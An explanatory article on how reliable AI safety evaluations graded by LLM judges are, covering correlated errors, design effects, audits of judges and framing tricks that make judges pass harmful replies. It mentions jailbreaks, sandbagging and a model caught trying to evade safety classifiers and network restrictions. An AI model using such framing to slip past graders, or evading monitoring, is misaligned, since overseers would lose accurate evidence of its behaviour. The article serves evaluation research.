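# How reliable are AI safety evaluations graded by AI models? Systematic error, correlated error and expert checks

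## What is a model-graded evaluation, and what are correlated errors?

A model-graded evaluation is a test of an AI system in which a language model, rather than a person, grades each of the system's answers or actions. Evaluators use these tests to estimate how often a chatbot complies with harmful requests, how much a model knows about dangerous subjects, and how often an AI agent (a model that acts on its own through tools such as a web browser) does something it should not. The grading model is called a judge, short for "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which comprises nine countries and the European Union, uses the longer term and gives "autograder" as a synonym.

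Judges are fast and cheap, so an evaluator can use them to grade thousands of responses that no team of experts would have time to read. But judges make mistakes, and their mistakes tend to resemble one another. Scattered mistakes tend to cancel out in an average, but recurring ones do not, and this causes most of the difficulty in interpreting these evaluations.

### From a prompt to a reported rate

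An evaluation consists of items, and in a test of harmful compliance each item starts as a prompt. Suppose the prompt asks for an email that impersonates a bank and tricks the reader into giving up a password. The evaluator sends the prompt to the tested model and stores the response. Suppose the response opens with two sentences about why such emails are illegal and then supplies a usable one.

The evaluator's software now builds a prompt for the judge that contains the original request, the response and a rubric. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science defines a rubric as a set of scoring levels with explicit criteria for each. A rubric for harmfulness may have only two levels, harmful and harmless. The judge writes a short text, often some reasoning followed by a grade, and the software extracts the grade as the verdict. The expert label is the grade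 that a qualified person gives the same item. An expert who reads the bank email to the end will label it harmful. If the judge's verdict is "harmless", perhaps because the response begins like a refusal, the verdict is an error.

The reported rate is the share of items graded harmful or the share graded harmless. For example, Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 had a harmless response rate of 98.76%, plus or minus 0.29 points, on requests that violate the company's usage policy. The rate alone doesn't show whether people or a judge model graded the responses.

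*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the standard reasoning behind the margin of error. If the items are treated as a random draw from a much larger population of possible items, the standard error of a rate p over n items is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. The formula assumes that the evaluator drew each item independently of the others. It also takes the scores as given, so it accounts for chance variation in which items were drawn but not for the possibility that the verdicts are wrong.

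### Why evaluators turned to judges

Earlier automatic methods compared a response with a reference text by matching strings or counting shared phrases. These methods work badly on long free-form answers, because a correct answer can take many forms. People can grade such answers, but Zheng, Chiang and colleagues called human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) and proposed strong language models as a substitute. They wrote 80 two-turn questions (MT-Bench), collected answers from six models, and had both GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, decide which of two answers was better. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human graders in 85% of votes, while the humans agreed with each other in 81%. With ties and inconsistent votes included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%.

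That result did a lot to make people trust AI judges, but it concerned preferences between two answers to ordinary questions. The paper says it "largely neglects safety" and only anticipates that a modified prompt would extend the method to it. MT-Bench also mainly compared pairs of answers, whereas safety evaluators usually need a judge to grade each response on its own against a rubric, because whether a response is harmful depends on that response alone.

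*Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND study (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), tested this single-response format on four sets of expert-graded answers. In several cases, an AI judge with one plain rubric matched or beat non-expert human graders using less than a thousandth of the time and money. The human comparison was a small pilot, and non-experts are a weaker comparison than experts. Still, savings that large explain why evaluators use AI judges despite knowing their weaknesses.

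One of the RAND test sets was HarmBench, a collection of attempts to make models comply with harmful requests. Grading responses to such attempts is probably the most familiar safety use of AI judges. Judges are also used to test models for dangerous knowledge, by grading whether long answers on subjects such as laboratory biology are correct and complete enough to help someone. This takes a much more detailed rubric. For advice on writing one, the International Network refers readers to *Long-Form Tasks* by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, which describes a method from the UK's AI Security Institute for measuring how useful models are to working scientists.

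Judges also search records of what agents did. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes an example from Anthropic's system card for that model. The company had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grade 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for signs of sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability) and for anything else that seemed concerning. A researcher then reviewed the transcripts with a nonzero sandbagging score or a concern score of at least 3 out of 10. Reviewing only flagged transcripts can expose false alarms but not the transcripts that the judge wrongly passed.

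Official guidance has been slower to cover these uses. The International Network's document deals mainly with capability tests and excludes safeguard testing, agent evaluations and tests of how a model is inclined to behave. Its definitions also apply to safety work, as does its advice to validate a judge against human judgements on a representative sample. But what safety evaluations try to detect is rare, which is a problem that capability tests mostly don't have.

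### How a judge can be wrong

A judge that labels each response harmful or harmless can miss a harmful response or flag a harmless one, and evaluators need a separate rate for each error. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful items that the judge flags, and the false positive rate is the share of truly harmless items that it flags. Both rates describe the judge's performance with a given rubric and kind of item. The evaluator wants to know the prevalence, which is the true share of harmful items in the evaluation and depends on the tested model and the prompts.

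Accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the expert label, does not distinguish missed harmful responses from false alarms. If 2% of responses are harmful, a judge that always answers "harmless" is 98% accurate but catches none of the harmful responses, so its sensitivity is zero. Prevalence can be far lower than 2%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that monitoring of internal use caught the model trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

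Errors also differ in whether they average out over many items. Random error varies independently from one item to the next, with the judge too strict on some responses and too lenient on others for reasons peculiar to each. These errors largely cancel in an average, and what remains shrinks with the square root of the number of items. Systematic error, or bias, shifts results in one direction. For example, a judge that tends to pass any response with a disclaimer at the top will understate the harmful rate by about the same amount over ten thousand items as over a hundred.

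Correlated error is related to bias but distinct from it. Errors are correlated when a mistake on one item makes a mistake on another more likely. Suppose a judge is too lenient on requests about fraud and too strict on requests about medicine. Its errors are correlated within each subject, but they might cancel out across many subjects, leaving no overall bias. Even then, the evaluator has less information than the number of items suggests, because the errors cancel out between subjects, and there may be few subjects. If the judge errs in the same direction on most subjects, it has both correlated errors and an overall bias.

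### Three correlations that are easily confused

The phrase "the judge's errors are correlated" can mean three separate things, and the bank email shows how they differ.

Suppose the evaluator made the email prompt from a template, a sentence with blanks, and created nine more prompts by filling the blanks with other institutions. Suppose also that the tested model begins all ten responses with the same disclaimer. If the judge passes one of these responses by mistake, it will probably pass several. This is correlation across items, in which one judge repeats the same error on different items. It limits how much the evaluator learns from a large set of similar cases.

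Now suppose the evaluator submits the original item to the same judge ten times. The verdicts may differ because language models generate text partly at random, and taking a majority vote can reduce the effect of occasional random errors. But if the judge passes the email because of the disclaimer, most of the ten runs will make the same error, which is called correlation across runs. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2026) measured this correlation in seven open-weight models, with ten verdicts per item, and found it strong in all seven.

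The last case is correlation across judges. The evaluator shows the email to models from several companies, hoping they have different blind spots, and they all pass it. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, recorded which items each of nine judges got wrong and measured the correlation between each pair of judges' errors. Together, the nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. They were judging whether one sentence follows from another, so the figure does not transfer directly to safety grading.

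Errors can be highly correlated in one way but not in another. A judge that returns the same verdict on every run has perfect correlation across runs, but its errors may still fall on unrelated items, in which case they average out well over a large and varied set of items. Two judges from different companies may make errors on the same items even if each judge's errors are scattered. An evaluator who deals with one kind of correlation, for instance by adding judges, may therefore still have the others.

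The intraclass correlation is the usual measure of how alike the members of a group are. It runs from 0, where they are no more alike than any others, to 1, where they are identical. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026), which put each question to its judges 50 times, uses it as psychologists do, to measure reliability, and by that convention a value below 0.60 is poor to moderate. A high correlation between errors is a problem, but a high value in this sense is desirable because it shows that the judge is consistent. A judge can still be consistent by repeating the same wrong verdict 50 times.

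### The design effect

Survey statisticians have long had a formula for what correlation costs. Score each item 1 if the judge's verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let σ² be the variance of that score, and let r be the correlation between the errors on any two items from the same template. The average error over a template's n items then has the variance

σ²/n × [1 + (n − 1)r].

The part before the bracket is the variance that n independent items would give. The bracket adjusts it for the correlation between items. Each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different items adds a covariance of rσ² to the variance of the total, and dividing the variance of the total by n² gives the variance of the average. Statisticians call the bracket, 1 + (n − 1)r, the design effect. Dividing the number of items by it gives the effective sample size, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), which is the number of independent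 items that would give the same variance. This equals n when r = 0 and falls to 1 when r = 1, however large n is.

Suppose an evaluator writes 100 templates and fills in each one ten times to make 1,000 items, and the judge's errors within a template have a correlation of 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. Ten items from one template therefore give about as much information as 10/3.7, or about 2.7, independent items, and the whole set gives about as much as 270.

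If the judge errs on 10% of items overall, a correlation of 0.3 means that when it gets one item wrong, it has a 37% chance of getting another item from the same template wrong. The correlation also widens the margin of error. Suppose experts label all 1,000 items and find the judge wrong on 100. Treating the items as independent gives a 95% interval of about 1.9 percentage points either side of 10%. With 270 effective items, it is about 3.6 points either side.

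The formula assumes that groups are the same size, that every pair within a group has the same correlation, and that templates are independent of each other. Miller describes a more general method, the clustered standard error, which uses the actual scores within each group, and applies it to the results of Anthropic models on three public tests. The standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, where many questions refer to the same passage, and from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM, which repeats each mathematics question in several languages. On the reading test RACE-H, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. Squaring the ratio of the two standard errors gives design effects of roughly 9, 3.5 and 1.2, so the 3.7 in the invented example is within the range of these results.

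Miller's figures, however, describe the tested models' scores rather than a judge's errors. Anyone with the data can analyse the scores, but a judge's errors can be identified only if an expert has labelled some of the same items. An evaluator without expert labels therefore cannot know what value of r to use in the formula.

The same formula applies to the other correlations, with a different n. Zhang and Martinez use it for repeated runs, where n is the number of verdicts on one item, and Kohli uses it for panels, where n is the number of judges. In every case, it widens the margin of error around an average but does not correct bias, which shifts the estimate itself.

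### A standing example

Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 responses from a tested model, of which 200 (2%) are truly harmful and 9,800 are harmless. The judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. These figures are invented, but a prevalence of about this size is realistic, since the harmless rate for Claude Opus 4.1 implies about 1.2% harmful responses. The evaluator doesn't know any of these rates in advance and has to estimate the share of harmful responses from the judge's 10,000 verdicts.

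## How often are judges wrong in safety evaluations?

Researchers have rarely measured the two error rates assumed in the standing example. When they have compared judges with human graders, the results have ranged from about 95% agreement on ordinary responses to little better than chance on responses to deliberate attacks. Much of this variation comes from which responses the researchers chose to check.

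### What developers publish

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a "safe completion rate" as its main measure for harmful requests, defined as the share of cases in which the model's response and actions do not break OpenAI's safety policies. OpenAI built these tests around conversations that its existing models did not yet handle well, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. It also advises against comparing the scores with those in older system cards, because policies, graders and datasets change over time. A new grader can therefore change a score even if the model behaves as before. The chapters on safe completions and on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) give no figure for how often the graders agree with people.

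Two of Anthropic's safety claims about Claude Opus 5.5 come without an error rate for the grading. The model's system card reports that its harmless response rate on single requests was slightly lower than Claude Opus 5's, mainly on requests about illegal substances. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) bases its main alignment claim on an automated audit that runs the model through thousands of simulated scenarios, where it got the best scores of any model to date.

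That gap matters more when the reported rates are small. A judge that wrongly flags only 1% of harmless responses would produce most of Claude Opus 4.1's apparent harmful rate of about 1.2%. If the judge wrongly flags one model's harmless responses slightly more often than another's, the first model will look slightly less safe.

### What benchmark authors find when they check

Researchers who publish a benchmark or a new defence sometimes compare their judge's labels with human labels, typically on a few hundred responses. *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* (2025) reports one of the more favourable results. Two annotators labelled 200 responses, half to harmful prompts and half to benign ones, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The judge matched their final label on 93.5%. Of its 13 mismatches, 8 concerned whether a terse, evasive answer counted as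 a refusal or as "other", and only 3 confused harmful compliance with refusal. The annotators had initially agreed with each other on 95%, so the judge had little room to do better.

Raw agreement, like accuracy, can be high simply because most items belong to one class, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa as well, which is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

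Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each assigned labels at their usual rates without looking at the items. Kappa is 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they agree on every item.

Two judges can agree on nearly all responses but disagree on many of those that either one flags as unsafe. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) had a second judge, GPT-4o, regrade 250 responses, and the two judges agreed on 95.2% of them. But one judge flagged only 21 responses as unsafe and the other 19, so they would have agreed on about 85% by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.67. These counts imply that both judges flagged the same 14 responses and that only one of them flagged another 12. They therefore agreed on just over half of the 26 responses that at least one of them flagged, which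 are the responses that determine the unsafe rate.

The researchers take the similar totals as a sign that their results do not depend on one judge's calibration. This is weak evidence, since two judges can reach similar totals by flagging different responses or by making the same mistakes. Their comparison with a human annotator is more informative. The annotator labelled 185 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, and agreement between the two on unsafe compliance had a kappa of 0.86. The researchers deliberately included extra unsafe responses in that sample, so the kappa doesn't measure the judge's accuracy on the full set.

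Kappa can also be low when a judge catches nearly all the harmful conversations. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a benchmark of counselling conversations, human annotators and the judge agreed on 78% to 87% of 100 dialogues, and the judge caught 92% to 95% of those the annotators called harmful, but kappa was 0.33 to 0.39. This happens when most of the dialogues are harmful and the judge also flags many of the harmless ones. *MHSafeEval* calls the alignment strong, although the scale it cites classes these kappa values as "fair".

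*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) checked an AI judge against a human annotator on agents that keep a memory of earlier tasks. The judge, a version of Claude Sonnet, graded 855 pairs of responses, each with one response that used the memory and one that didn't. Among responses without memory, it caught 79 of the 83 that the annotator called unsafe and wrongly flagged 35 of the 772 safe ones. Among responses with memory, it caught 175 of 177 but wrongly flagged 112 of 678. The paper mainly studied failures caused by the memory. The judge's verdicts gave 161 of these, about twice the 81 given by the annotator's labels, even though the two agreed on about 91% of pairs.

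Some studies have no human labels to compare judges' verdicts with. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) measures how consistent judges are with themselves and each other on six safety criteria, on the reasoning that real evaluations often lack a reference answer. When two judges give opposite verdicts on the same criterion, at least one must be wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which one, or how often both judges are wrong.

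### Why accuracy depends on the mix of items

Overall accuracy is an average of a judge's accuracy on harmful responses (its sensitivity) and on harmless ones (one minus its false positive rate), weighted by how many of each the sample contains. If p is the prevalence, then

accuracy = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − false positive rate).

The same judge can therefore score differently on two samples without behaving any differently. The effect on precision, the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful, is much greater:

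precision = p × sensitivity / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false positive rate].

In *SARSteer* (2025), which tests a defence for models that take audio input, annotators labelled 500 responses without knowing the judge's verdicts. The judge caught 183 of the 186 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones, which gives a sensitivity of 98.4% and a false positive rate of 13.7%. The researchers found that the false alarms came from safe responses that touched on a dangerous topic. The table applies these two rates to three mixes of safe and unsafe responses, of which only the middle one is the labelled sample.

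| Truly unsafe responses | Accuracy | Responses flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 86.5% | 15.4% | 12.8% |
| 37.2% (the labelled sample) | 90.8% | 45.2% | 81.0% |
| 80% | 96.0% | 81.4% | 96.6% |

In the labelled sample, about four in five flags were correct. If only 2% of responses were unsafe, about one in eight flags would be correct, even though accuracy would fall by only four points. This calculation assumes that the researchers did not use the judge's verdicts to choose which responses to label. If they labelled extra flagged responses, for instance, the sample would overstate both the sensitivity and the false positive rate.

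Misbehaviour is normally rare in tests of recent models, so many flags may be false alarms. OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra's work on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and reports that it received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also describes such behaviour as very rare overall. When real cases are that rare, most flags can be false alarms even if the false positive rate is low. The drop in flags might then mean that Astra misbehaves half as often, or it might partly mean that Astra's ordinary work sets off fewer false alarms.

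The table holds sensitivity and the false positive rate fixed while the mix changes. In practice these rates change too, because some harmless responses are much easier to recognise as harmless than others. For example, a flat refusal is easier to recognise than a response that discusses a dangerous topic at length but withholds the crucial part. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, the same judge had a false positive rate of 4.5% on responses without memory and 16.5% on responses with it. Adjusting for prevalence would not have predicted the second figure from the first.

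Researchers can also choose hard items on purpose. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two of the researchers labelled 240 responses, with extra weight on those where automatic judges had disagreed. They called 108 of them ambiguous or only partly compliant. On the 132 clear ones, GPT-4o matched their label 103 times (78%) and Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to classify unsafe content, 102 times. Agreement was well below that in most of the checks above, as expected from a sample chosen for disagreement. Neither GPT-4o's 22% error rate on these hard responses nor 95% agreement on ordinary ones can be assumed to hold for the other kind.

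### An audit of judges on adversarial responses

The largest of these checks on hard items is *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by researchers at the Technical University of Munich, Mila and the Université de Montréal. (It is unrelated to *The Coin Flip Judge*, the study of repeated verdicts in the previous section.) The researchers argued that developers validate safety judges on fixed sets of typical responses, but evaluators then use the judges on very different responses. Attacks distort what a model writes, models differ in style, and some kinds of harm are harder to recognise than others.

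The researchers started with 100 randomly chosen behaviours from HarmBench, each a description of something harmful that a model should refuse to do. They ran several attacks, plus a baseline that just asked for the behaviour, against four openly available models: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen-3-32B. People then graded 6,642 of the responses from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves and hired labellers for the other 4,272 through Labelbox, a commercial service. The hired labellers had to pass a ten-example quiz before starting. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments, they agreed with 95% of the labels on whether the response was harmful.

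The four judges were Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3. The researchers compared them on a subset of 2,746 responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each pairing of attack and model, so random guessing would be right half the time. The overall accuracies they report for individual judges include 0.51, 0.54 and 0.59.

Simply moving the threshold for calling a response harmful would not make JailJudge's verdicts reliable on responses from Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers tested this with the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen harmful response a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would achieve 0.5, and JailJudge ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack.

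Accuracy also varied with the attack, the tested model, the topic and the individual behaviour. On the baseline requests, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from the larger Gemma. These comparisons are less certain than the overall result because the balanced subset has an average of only about 137 responses for each pairing of attack and model. That gives a margin of error of about eight points either side, even if the errors are independent. Several responses may concern the same behaviour, which would widen the margin.

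### What the errors do to attack success rates

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of behaviours for which an attack obtained a harmful response. They commonly count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of the responses it obtained, so each additional response is another chance for a false alarm. The standing judge has a false positive rate of 5%. If its errors were independent, it would flag at least one of ten harmless responses 40% of the time and at least one of twenty 64% of the time. In practice, errors on similar responses tend to coincide, so the chance of a false alarm would rise more slowly, but attacks that make many attempts would still have an advantage.

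Evaluations of the newest models can have the same structure. In one of its jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counts the model as succeeding only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all of an attacker's attempts. A single false alarm would turn a success into a failure, so false alarms would make the model look less safe as the number of attempts grows.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for false alarms by multiplying each attack's success rate by the judge's precision on that attack. In the comparison the paper highlights, this moved an attack called Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest, so a ranking based on the judge alone would have been badly misleading. The correction doesn't account for harmful responses that the judge misses, though. The standing judge flags 180 of the 200 harmful responses and 490 harmless ones. It therefore flags 6.7% of all responses, with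 a precision of 27%. Multiplying the two gives 1.8%, slightly below the true 2%, because the judge missed 20 harmful responses.

The researchers also recommend collecting several flagged responses for each behaviour before concluding that an attack worked. If 22% of flags are correct and the errors are independent, there is a 71% chance that at least one of five is correct. But if the judge flags all five for the same mistaken reason, the other four provide no further evidence that the attack worked.

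### When the judges agree and are wrong

On several behaviours, the judges were consistently wrong even though their average agreement score was close to 1, the score for a unanimous verdict. The researchers scored agreement on each response as 1 minus the entropy (a measure of how evenly the verdicts split), so four judges score 1 if they are unanimous, about 0.19 if they split three against one, and 0 if they split two against two. They then compared the average score for each behaviour with the judges' accuracy on it.

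The same pattern appeared on individual responses. Each judge's accuracy was measured on the responses that all the other judges got wrong. If the judges made their mistakes independently, this would be about the same as the judge's overall accuracy. One judge's accuracy fell from 0.54 overall to 0.17 on these responses, where reversing all its verdicts would have made it far more accurate. Two other judges had accuracies of 0.30 and 0.23 on the responses that all the others got wrong.

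Part of this drop may come from a bias the judges share. If all four tend to flag too many responses, the ones that three of them get wrong will mostly be harmless, and the fourth will tend to flag those too. Mistaken human labels may also contribute, since a label that every judge contradicts is more likely than most to be wrong. But given the 95% agreement in the researchers' own review, label errors are unlikely to explain a drop this large.

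### How far the headline holds

The researchers say that judges in adversarial evaluations perform "only slightly better than a random coin-flip". That is accurate for the responses they labelled, but these were an unusual selection. To save effort, they first ran another judge, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, on all the attack outputs, and people then labelled only the outputs it flagged. Most attempts had produced plain refusals or irrelevant text, which any reasonable judge would mark as safe. The filter therefore removed most of the items that the four judges would have got right.

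The running example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose experts label only the 670 responses that the first judge flagged, 180 of them harmful and 490 harmless. An evaluator then tests a second judge on an equal mix of harmful and harmless responses drawn from those 670. The second judge has the same sensitivity and false positive rate as the first over all 10,000 responses. If it also makes exactly the same mistakes, it flags every response in the mix and is right 50% of the time. Over the full 10,000, the same judge is right 94.9% of the time.

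The filter alone would not have this effect. If the second judge's mistakes were independent of the first's, it would wrongly flag only 5% of the 490 harmless responses, and its accuracy on the equal mix would be 92.5%. So the near-chance results point to a real problem. Either the four judges share many of StrongREJECT's false alarms, or these responses are hard for judges in general. The audit can't show how accurate the judges would be on everything the attacks produced. It also can't show how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the responses it passed.

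Filtering for flagged responses makes sense when an evaluator wants to tell whether a reported jailbreak is real, because that depends on how often the judge's flags are correct. To estimate the judge's overall accuracy, the evaluator needs a sample that includes the easy refusals.

The result is also limited by the choice of judges. All four were classifiers fine-tuned for safety and taken from 2024 papers, and the HarmBench classifier is built on Llama 2. Many current evaluations instead give a rubric to a much larger general-purpose model, and Dev and colleagues at RAND found low error on HarmBench responses with judges of that kind. The researchers who tested the four classifiers expect the underlying mechanisms to carry over to newer models being evaluated, but they did not test newer judges.

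The human labels measured compliance, meaning whether the model tried to do what the request asked. Code that would not run, instructions that would fail and partial help with many caveats could all still count as harmful. A judge that counted responses as harmful only if they would really help someone cause harm would therefore be marked wrong for passing useless ones. OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test uses a standard closer to this judge's, since it scores whether responses "could meaningfully facilitate harmful requests". The broad definition favours the judges on false alarms, however, because if human graders find a flagged response harmless even when partial compliance counts as harm, they are unlikely to call it dangerous under a stricter definition.

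Some of the paper's figures also conflict. The number of labels is 6,642 in most places but 6,442 in one, and only 6,642 equals the sum of the two groups of labels. The text describes four attack methods but lists five, counting the baseline. It also gives 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, so either the counts or the percentages are swapped. The counts must be right, because the paper also reports that the number of responses falls with each step from grade 1 to grade 5. Grades 1 and 2 must then make up at least 40% of the total, so the harmless share can't be 22%. On this reading, about four in five of the responses that StrongREJECT flagged and people labelled were harmless, so the set is far from the "relatively balanced" one the paper describes. None of these errors affects the near-chance accuracy on the balanced subset.

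The researchers also offer two sets of items for future use. ReliableBench keeps the 41 behaviours on which judges did best, which raises average accuracy to 70% from a baseline that the paper gives as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Using it would reduce grading error, but the evaluator would be measuring safety only on the harms that are easiest to judge. JudgeStressTest collects 971 responses on which at most one of the four judges was right. An evaluator can test a current judge on it, but almost any judge whose mistakes differ from those of the original four will look much better than they do, because the selection rule keeps their average accuracy at or below 25%.

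## Why does a judge repeat the same mistake across items?

A judge uses the same model and rubric for every item, so a feature that misleads it in one response can mislead it in every other response with that feature. Researchers have traced repeated mistakes to several causes, some of which affect one tested model more than another and can make the less safe model look safer.

### Apologies and other surface features

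Models often apologize when they refuse harmful requests, so an apology is a useful clue that a response is safe. But it can mislead, as with the bank email that opens like a refusal and then gives the attacker what he asked for. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested how much judges rely on such clues. They collected 2,303 pairs of responses to 576 prompts on subjects such as misinformation and self-harm, and altered the responses in ways that should not affect their safety. They added an apology at the start, a citation to a fake source or a friendly offer of further help, or reworded the response at greater length. They also swapped the order of the two responses. Eleven judges from five model families then decided which response in each pair was safer, or called a tie.

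In the first test, each pair consisted of a response and a copy of it with one of these alterations, so the right answer was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the copy with the apology so often that the copy's wins exceeded its losses by 97 percentage points. The margin was 83 points for GPT-4o and 67 for Claude 3 Haiku. The apology had almost no effect on Command R Plus, while the smaller Command R preferred the original by 49 points.

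The second test was closer to real use. The two responses came from different models, and the researchers added the apology to all of one model's responses. The effect was smaller because the judges had real differences to compare, but the apology still moved that model's win rate by up to 15 points, and by more than 2 points for nine of the eleven judges. The order of the responses mattered even more, with a shift of 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku. An evaluator can largely cancel the order effect by showing each pair in both orders, but there is no such simple fix for an apology that a model wrote itself. The order effect also doesn't arise when a judge grades one response at a time.

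Checking a judge against human labels may not reveal the problem. The eleven judges agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 62% to 71% of pairs, but Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judges that agreed more with humans were not necessarily more resistant to the alterations. If most of the safe responses in a validation set contain an apology, a judge that only detects apologies will agree with people fairly well.

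These judges date from 2024 or earlier and were comparing pairs. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested verdicts on single responses, using 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals from a public jailbreak benchmark. The researchers added fixed sentences before or after each reply without changing the reply itself. A short refusal in front of the harmful text turned 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts into "safe" ones, but only 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Meta's Llama Guard 4 changed 12.3% of its correct verdicts when a preface presented the harmful text as course material. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b changed no more than 1.2% with any of the added sentences.

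So this weakness is specific to particular judges and largely systematic. With the course preface, Llama Guard 4 wrongly passed 11.9% of the harmful replies on all three repeat runs. Ordinary disclaimers and moralising changed about 2% of the two vulnerable judges' correct verdicts, far fewer than an explicit refusal or a false claim about the purpose of the text did. The general-purpose judges in the study were small or mid-sized models, so the largest current models may do better.

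Length seems to affect judges less than people often assume. In *Safer or Luckier?*, longer rewordings moved win rates by less than 2.5 points, and in the first test most of the judges that reacted to length preferred the shorter version. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) compared one model's short stock refusals with another's much longer ones, and its judge gave both the same average harm score after rounding. The researchers did not vary length independently of content, so this is weaker evidence than the rewording experiment.

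Judges can also miss harmful content because of the form it takes. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese safety questions, includes acrostics, in which the first characters of the lines spell out a message. All seven safety judges in the study missed most of the unsafe acrostics, though most of the judges caught harmful role-play more often. One judge also marked as safe a translation of a passage that glamorised smoking and dismissed its health risks, apparently because translation looked like a harmless task. An overall accuracy score would not show these failures.

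### Rubrics that allow more than one reading

The rubric can cause a repeated error even when the judge model can reach the right verdict. Zhou and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini with two rubrics. The 19.9% error above came from the first, even though it included a warning that a response is unsafe if it begins by refusing and then supplies the details. The second was shorter, with instructions to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing and to grade only whether specific, actionable harmful content was present. With the second rubric, the same added refusal changed only 1.7% of correct verdicts.

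Other rubrics don't make clear what a verdict means. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* prompts its judge to say whether anything in the response can be considered unsafe or harmful, but then defines "yes" as meaning that the response is safe. A judge that answers the question as worded will give the opposite verdict from one that follows the definition. The phrase "can be considered" also sets no threshold, so a response that mentions a dangerous chemical to warn against it might count as unsafe.

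Wording like this also confuses people, but a group of human graders will probably read it in several ways, and some of their differences will cancel out. A judge gets the same wording for every item and is likely to apply the same reading each time. Suppose the tested model writes the bank email but leaves a blank where the link should go, and the rubric doesn't mention incomplete material. If the judge treats the blank as making the email harmless, it will probably pass every incomplete email in the set.

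Clearer criteria help, but the error rate can remain very high. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had a judge check whether responses had followed instructions that a program could also verify. When told what counted as acceptable, the judge wrongly flagged 40.5% of correctly followed instructions as violations, down from 55.3%.

### Evidence the judge never sees

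A judge can't check a claim against a document it doesn't have, whatever rubric it uses. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a user who asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The AI system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to say, although one of them gave a price range per square foot. The reply reads like a careful answer, and a judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the researchers also showed the judge the passages, it flagged the error.

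They then measured the effect on 1,100 claims that people had already checked against source documents. They scored each judge by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on faulty claims and its accuracy on sound ones, so guessing scores 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but without the documents it scored far lower than the cheapest did with them.

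Missing evidence can produce false alarms as well as missed errors. On a set of news summaries, a judge without the original article flagged 93% of the faulty sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 31% of the correct ones. The evidence also has to be relevant. In a test on retrieved passages, giving the judge an unrelated source of similar length raised false alarms per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9, while the correct source lowered them to 7.5.

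These experiments concern factual errors, but the same limit applies to safety judges given only part of what an agent did. If an agent reports that it stayed within its permissions, a judge needs the agent's instructions and the record of its tool calls to check this. Kumar and colleagues point out that standard judge prompts have no place for either. An evaluator who uses such a prompt will miss this kind of misbehaviour in every transcript where the final message looks fine.

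A judge without a source may also grade answers by whether they match its own. On one set of questions, a judge flagged 20% of the correct answers when it saw only the answers, and 54% when it also saw the questions. The researchers suggest that seeing the question led the judge to produce its own answer and mark down those that differed. They can't be sure, because the two prompts also differed in wording.

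### Mistakes shared with the tested model

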